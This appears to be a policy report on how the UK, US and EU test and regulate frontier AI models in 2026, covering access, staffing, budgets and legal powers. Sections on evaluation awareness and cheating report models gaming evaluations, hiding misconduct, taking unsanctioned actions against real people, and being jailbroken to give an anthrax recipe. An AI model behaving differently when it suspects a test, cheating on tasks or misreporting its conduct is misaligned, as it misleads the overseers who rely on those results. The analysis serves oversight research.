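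The developer also decides what to publish. With each new model, most companies release a system card that describes their tests and the results. The EU's Code of Practice names the stages of development at which signatories must disclose some information. Martino Lena points out that signatories still define what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can comply while disclosing little. Some companies volunteer a good deal. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, that the company was releasing the model anyway, and that it would accept no further loss of this kind. Officials could read about that decision only after OpenAI had made it.

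Outsiders can seldom check such documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards at length, admitted in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking the company's word for what its new model could do. He thought this safe because Anthropic had demonstrated many of the security flaws the model had found and large technology firms had joined its programme to fix them, so a false claim would soon have come out.

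Pre-release testing lets a government check some claims for itself. In a November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that its new institute, now UK AISI, would test models before and after release. Developers take part under voluntary agreements, so each company decides whether to hand over a model, when, and which version. UK AISI often tests a snapshot, a copy saved before the developer finished the model. UK law sets no minimum testing period.

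Access also varies in depth. A tester with ordinary access can send the model requests and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also inspect the computations inside the model and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that without white-box access, governments and outside testers may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would gain from such access, but the developers' own practice supports its argument. Anthropic examines the internals of its models when judging their behaviour, and an outsider with ordinary access cannot repeat that analysis.

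Testers and developers also have to agree on which safeguards stay on during a test. In July 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, switched off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such tests show what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way round the filters. They do not show what an ordinary customer can do, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed to The Indian Express that the public cannot get the versions tested. A regulator needs results both with and without classifiers, because the same product would look much more dangerous in one test than in the other.

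The testers' own government makes the last choice, about who is told what. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a September letter that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet and had then offered a date when Parliament was away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). In the US, the White House may be told first, since officials there have asked CAISI's staff to report to them informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

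### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Access depends on goodwill, so it can lapse without anyone breaking a rule. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even foreign employees of US companies, and the department lifted it less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). UK AISI had already seen both models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that only a handful of organisations had had them before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the ban worried the institute's counterparts elsewhere. According to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to US government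 information before Washington did anything similar.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than its public models, and gave it only to approved organisations in the US. UK AISI did not get it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the Financial Times, notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Some officials in London suspected that the company had acted at Washington's request, though Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same report, describes this as unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

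Later that month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the institute's account in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled out the institute. UK AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the letter's main argument, that the institute can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

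That argument is reasonable for capabilities, because the leading developers are close together and a test of Astra gives a fair idea of what a rival's best model can do. It works less well for behaviour, which can differ sharply between models of the same generation. In the July tests, UK AISI counted 19 actions it had not sanctioned, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute that had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol would have formed a much milder view of what to expect.

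On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, US agencies must have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before the British started.

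The US has a real security reason to review frontier models first, since a model that finds software vulnerabilities gives an advantage to whoever has it before those vulnerabilities are fixed. But this puts other governments at a disadvantage. If UK AISI has to wait until a model is on sale, it can test the public version like any customer, but it loses its head start and may not get a version without safeguards. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier AI.

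This has not happened so far. In October Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. By December the institute had published results from testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it had regained early access to Anthropic's strongest line of models. But Narayan did not promise that this would last. The minister said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The EU was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in early September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

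### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders at least knew about the model in the Mythos 5.1 dispute, but developers also use models that they have not released, and some that they never will. In April 2026, while only a few customers had Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its own staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, producing data and other long tasks. Anthropic's researchers had 24 hours to test its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intends) before staff could use it in tools that let it act on its own, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card (*Section 4a*). Anthropic ran that check, judged the result, and rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than before.

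A model may do more harm inside an AI company than outside it. UK AISI explains that if a model does safety research badly or dishonestly, the next models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The institute therefore simulates an AI company's working environment, puts a model in it as a research assistant, and watches whether it sabotages the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in tests that included a pre-release version of Claude. This is some reassurance, but the tests took place in a simulated company, on models that a developer chose to hand over.

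Even overseers with unusually deep access, such as METR had at Anthropic, can miss the model that matters most. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research refers to an internal system called Model 4, but METR's testers received an early version of Model 3, from which Anthropic made Mythos 5.2. The two models are fairly close in ability, so the difference may not have mattered much, but outsiders could not check. OpenAI has also used an unnamed model. In July 2026 it disclosed that an agent running on this model had misbehaved during an internal security test, and it then took the model offline.

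The law gives officials limited information about models that developers use internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of that risk. The developers write these summaries, which are confidential. SB 53 also requires a fuller report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others.

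The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to placing a model on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may give officials some warning. The Act's preamble says the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, but also that they should always apply to models with systemic risk. A company and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the duties cover a very powerful model that the company never puts on the market. The Act does not explicitly require a company to say how much of its own research such a model is doing.

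Placing inspectors inside companies would narrow this gap. A few days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, though it can presumably withdraw that promise. Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams into frontier laboratories.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a regulator that receives every model in good time will learn less from a good test result than it would have a few years ago, because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers and, with white-box access, in its internal computations.

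UK AISI reported in December 2026 that, in the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do.

Earlier figures are lower, but they measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which could usually tell when it was being evaluated but rarely mentioned it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview. The figure for how often awareness affected Mythos 5.2's behavior comes from Anthropic's system card, as reported in cheema's (2026) blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

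| Model | Who measured | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Correctly identified a test as a test | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Disclosed that it knew | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Awareness of a test shaped something the model did | 43% |
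| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

The rows use different measures, so they don't form a single trend. Anthropic's 43% is the share of transcripts in which an AI judge, with evidence from the model's internals, linked awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.1 had scored 35% and Claude Opus 5 32% on the same measure, so awareness is rising even when measured consistently, but more slowly than the jump from 29% to 96% suggests.

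A short calculation shows what this means for a regulator. Let *p* be its estimate, before testing, that a model is unsafe, and *d* the probability that the test catches an unsafe model. If safe models always pass, then the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe after all is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

In a purely illustrative case, a regulator starts with a 10% estimate, *p*, that a model is unsafe. If the test catches 90% of unsafe models, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1%. If unsafe models mostly behave well whenever they suspect a test, so that the detection rate, *d*, falls to 10%, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%, and the regulator learns almost nothing.

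The regulator cannot work out *d* from the 96% figure, because a model may suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to do. It needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

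Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real people will be harmed. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI exercise in July, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Regulators can therefore still learn much from a failed test, although a model's awareness of being tested makes a pass less informative.

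UK AISI's conclusion is more limited than its headline figure might suggest. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected, but they do not conclude that monitoring has stopped working. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, but that it remained "highly uncertain".

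Capability tests can also mislead overseers because models can cheat on them. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five leading models it tested, each over 475 runs, had sometimes cheated by breaking the rules of the task. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that this can make a model look more capable than it is. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. But stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, and the institute thinks training matters more than ability, which suggests that developers could reduce cheating.

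Regulators have dealt with products that recognise tests before. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars on the road. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas no developer is known to have trained an AI model to recognise tests in order to deceive a regulator, but the remedy is similar. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main form of control, which should shift towards gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. In live monitoring, one AI model usually reads the actions and reasoning of another, a method that UK AISI now finds harder to rely on.

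### What outside testing has achieved

Outside testing is still useful. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute published its cybersecurity results for Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026, and the government wrote to business leaders about the risk two days later, so the first two steps of oversight took about a week for that model (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

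Testers have also found flaws that developers then fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. In June 2026 the US government imposed a ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it had learned of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow, but it tightened the safeguards and offered the government more early access, and the ban ended.

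Governments may see more of AI than they saw of older technologies at the same age. Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, a liquid form of an antibacterial drug killed more than a hundred people because its maker had used a poisonous solvent without testing it. The US had no federal safety standards for new cars until a 1966 law, some seventy years after the first American cars went on sale. The UK had a public institute for testing frontier models less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

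Overseers have less independent access to AI models than to cars. The US agency that rates cars for crash safety buys them from dealers, so the manufacturer doesn't get to pick the car. A testing institute can buy access to a public AI model in the same way, with the safeguards on, but it has to ask the developer for anything not yet on sale.

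## Staff, money and independence of oversight bodies

Once a testing institute has a model, its staff have to work out what the model can do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of questions until the chatbot gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

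A test like this requires people who can write the algorithm and people who know enough biology to judge whether the recipe would work. It also requires computing power and access to a version of the model. The institute's leaders must be free to report the findings, even when they embarrass a company or a minister.

Agents take more work to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor explains in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to go through every step it took.

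The amount of computing power affects the answer as well as the speed of getting it. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that a tester sees at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A tester who can afford only ten will probably report that the model can't do the task, and an attacker with a bigger budget will probably find out that it can. UK AISI reported a related effect in March 2026, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget.

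### Size and budget

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, and 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety unit at 36, and a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) puts it at about 40.

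These differences are small compared with the estimates of how many staff the office needs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) says enforcement would probably take more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. Most of these figures come from people who want strict enforcement, so they are partly requests for a bigger budget. Even the lowest is more than twice the safety unit's current size.

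The office had 125 staff in late 2025 and has since passed its original target of 140. Soares found that the Commission had only proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was expanding by that number.

CAISI received $10m from Congress in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15m. UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66m (roughly $88m), according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is almost six times CAISI's budget with the loan and almost nine times its budget without it, which explains why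 published comparisons differ.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in the safety unit (July 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | 38 posts, if the 2027 EU budget includes them |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | $10m, or about $15m with the loan (2026) | $20m a year in one bill, $100m in a draft of another |
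| UK AISI | About 100 (May 2026) | About £66m | A further £120m, announced in October 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. At October's rate of $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents would cost about $600,000 over a working year. CAISI's whole appropriation would cover the agents of about 17 such researchers.

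Regulators of older dangerous technologies are much larger than the bodies overseeing AI. In the mid-2020s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget of around $900m to oversee fewer than a hundred power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material. It took decades to build. In 1954 Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of both licensing private reactors and promoting nuclear power. Critics objected to this conflict of interest for years before Congress created the separate regulator, which opened in 1975 and began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants a few years later.

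An AI regulator may never need 2,800 people, since it has only a handful of frontier developers to watch and no pipework to inspect. But a reactor changes little over forty years, while a leading developer may release several models in one year, and each needs its own testing.

### Recruiting against the industry

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical staff, using official pay scales for the public bodies and figures from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi for the companies.

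| Employer | Base pay, senior technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and over $724,000 for some roles |

The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. But EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, though still very wide. Policy and legal staff at the AI Office also earn $52,000 to $109,000, while those they will face at the companies earn $199,000 to $290,000.

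The comparison with UK AISI matters more to the EU than the one with OpenAI. No government will match the companies' pay, but the British institute pays its technical staff well above the EU's scale and has recruited from universities, technology companies and the intelligence services. Xander Davies, who leads the team that got the anthrax recipe, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People like Davies accept lower pay for work they think important, but there is probably a limit to how much less they will accept.

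Higher pay would not solve all of the EU's problems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reports of slow recruitment, heavy internal paperwork and pressure to balance the nationalities of staff. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

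Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the US has the same problem, because the experts CAISI wants could easily earn more elsewhere. Kratsios hopes to attract them for "tours of duty", a few years in government between other jobs. That is a realistic way to hire, but many of a regulator's best people will then have come from the companies it tests, and may expect to go back.

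### Expertise and computing power on loan

Few people have trained a frontier model anywhere but at an AI developer. A public body that refuses to hire anyone who has worked for a developer therefore excludes most of the people who know how these models work, but hiring them freely risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer's account of CAISI describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, and careers like his are a large part of the reason.

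Testers depend on the companies for computing power as well. UK AISI has priority access to the country's public supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the EU AI Office is supposed to get the computing it needs. Renting from commercial cloud providers could be risky, because the tests may involve dangerous models and sensitive data. Even testers with access to public computers usually have to test the strongest models on the developers' own servers, because developers keep those models there, and must either pay for the usage or ask for it free.

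After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report about the incident. According to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, they worked unpaid, lacked some of the relevant files, and relied on $400,000 of usage credits from OpenAI, the company they were investigating. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Frazier, who fears a "tokenocracy" in which only those with access to chips and models can hold the developers to account.

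Governments also accept gifts from AI companies. The UK announced £165m for a national AI biosecurity initiative in its October 2026 budget, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200m in credits and access, which at face value is more than the Treasury is providing. The initiative will use AI to guard against biological threats and will not regulate the two companies, so their contribution does not prove regulatory capture. But it gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with them while deciding how to regulate them.

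Industry funding doesn't have to compromise a regulator. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, and those companies can't choose how much to pay or stop paying when they are unhappy with an inspector. An AI developer that gives a tester credits for using its models can choose how many to give and can stop giving them. If the tests run on the developer's own servers, it may also be able to see what the tester asks the model.

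### CAISI in 2026

The US centre began the year short of money but respected by the developers whose models it tested. In April the Commerce Department brought in Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. Burns lasted four days before the White House intervened. According to the Washington Post, whose account MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats, White House officials had only just realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since February, when the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over about a week later.

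In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, traces the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order created a new group to do CAISI's existing work. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong.

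CAISI kept testing models, but the results seem to have had little effect on decisions. It appears to have examined Anthropic's models days before its parent, the Commerce Department, barred foreigners from using them that month. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. Commerce was a member, but CAISI was "notably absent", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

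Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, and the department gave no reason, Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that a department official later said the appointment had always been temporary. If so, the centre had been without a permanent director since Burns left. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

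Members of Congress began to ask in August why the reports had stopped, but they were unlikely to get a reply from the Commerce Department. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) quotes an October letter in which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, says the department has not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department and does not mention CAISI. Congress also has little technical expertise of its own, because it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

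On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, CAISI staff were reporting informally to the White House. That month, the White House declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite having settled a freedom-of-information lawsuit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

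The administration says it made the move because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and CAISI's leaders should work closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is plausible, given how little the centre's tests had mattered in June, and AP reports that some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced evidence of a changed finding, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check.

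Security concerns may justify some of the secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But they hardly justify publishing nothing, since UK AISI also works with its country's security agencies and still published its Mythos Preview results.

### What money would fix

House members from both parties want to give CAISI more money. A bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, which the House science committee passed unanimously in June, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20m a year for it. Obernolte thinks it needs "closer to $100 million". FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead blame a procedural rule that stops the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, currently $20m. With $20m, the centre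 would still have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that this would let it do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

A budget of $100m for CAISI would slightly exceed UK AISI's. It would pay for more testers, better salaries and enough computing to run a test a hundred times instead of ten, which might help CAISI find more vulnerabilities. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. Money may not fully explain the difference, because CAISI could have given its findings to the government and not to the companies.

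More money would not have prevented most of what happened to CAISI in 2026. Its appropriation was $10m both in the year it published reports and in the year it stopped publishing them. Burns did not leave over pay, and a bigger staff would not have given the centre a place in the June discussions. CAISI also lacks the legal powers to make companies or agencies act on test results, and a larger budget would not provide them.

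Writing the centre into law is meant to deal with some of this, since an administration would find it harder to abolish a body created by Congress. The Pentagon's testing office shows how limited that protection can be. Congress requires the office, which checks whether new weapons work, to put its annual reports online. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the office had also moved its reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login for holders of a military identity card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses from the reports. Members of Congress could cite the law in a letter of protest, but it did not keep the reports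 public.

CAISI's parent department, Commerce, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with the job of criticizing the country's most valuable products, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power conflicted with its job of regulating it. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of the standards agency, possibly to become a separate body within Commerce. Some members of the science committee have considered the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, but CAISI would still answer to the president under any of these arrangements.

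### How much a small body can do

UK AISI is a good argument against judging oversight by headcount. With about 100 people, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Britain did not need decades to build the institute, and other governments now use it as a blueprint.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR employs 30 people and looks almost only at risks from agents, and they conclude that an AI Office with 38 people on safety can't cover those risks and all the others. The comparison also supports a more hopeful reading, since METR's 30 people produce some of the most influential measurements in the field.

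UK AISI has a small staff but a large budget, about £660,000 for each employee. Even if all 100 employees earned the top technical salary, pay would take only about a fifth of the total, leaving most of the money for computing, outside research and other costs. The institute is also well connected in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. CAISI has similar talent but neither the money nor the connections, so the British record is weak evidence that 30 experts on $15m could do as much.

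A tester needs to make a model misbehave only once, but an enforcer has to show that a company broke a rule, hear its defence and be ready to win in court. The EU AI Office has to do this for many companies. By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed the Code of Practice, and Meta, which had not, still has to obey the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of the think tank SaferAI estimates that the office has about 35 enforcement staff and wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is probably the best use of so few people, though Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all resources to hacking and loss of control because those risks are in the headlines.

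UK AISI has kept its independence so far because successive governments have wanted it to succeed. Like CAISI, it is part of a government department, so a minister who disliked its findings could try to stop it from publishing them.

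## Who has the legal power to stop a model

UK AISI can find a safety gap in a model but cannot order the developer to fix it. In December 2026, only two public bodies had a way to keep a frontier model off the market. The European Commission can do so under the AI Act, and the US Commerce Department improvised a way in June 2026 using a 2018 export law.

The table below covers powers that apply specifically to frontier models. It leaves out general law, such as consumer protection and product liability, under which a court could act against any product.

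| Jurisdiction | Who can demand information | Who can order changes | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission | The Commission, with fines for refusal | The Commission, by requesting withdrawal or, in urgent cases, by interim order |
| UK | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| California, New York and Illinois | State officials, who receive safety plans and incident reports | Nobody | Nobody |
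| US federal government | Committees of Congress, by subpoena | Nobody directly | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals only |

### The European Union's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also start an evaluation after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

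Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can talk to the developer first, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering to change their conduct.

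The Commission settled the details of access in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. It can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers are doing. The AI Office therefore has a legal right to the white-box access that Apollo Research wants and that UK AISI can get only by agreement. It is unclear whether a safety unit of 38 people can make much use of it.

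Article 101 sets the fines. If *R* is the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the most it can have to pay is

max(0.03 × *R*, €15 million)

so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to those failures too. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Still, 3% of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales, and the law counts the previous year. An AI company that has tripled its revenue since then would lose less than four days' sales at its current rate.

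Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, and it can enforce the request with a fine. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine. A developer that refused to withdraw a dangerous model could keep selling it throughout this process.

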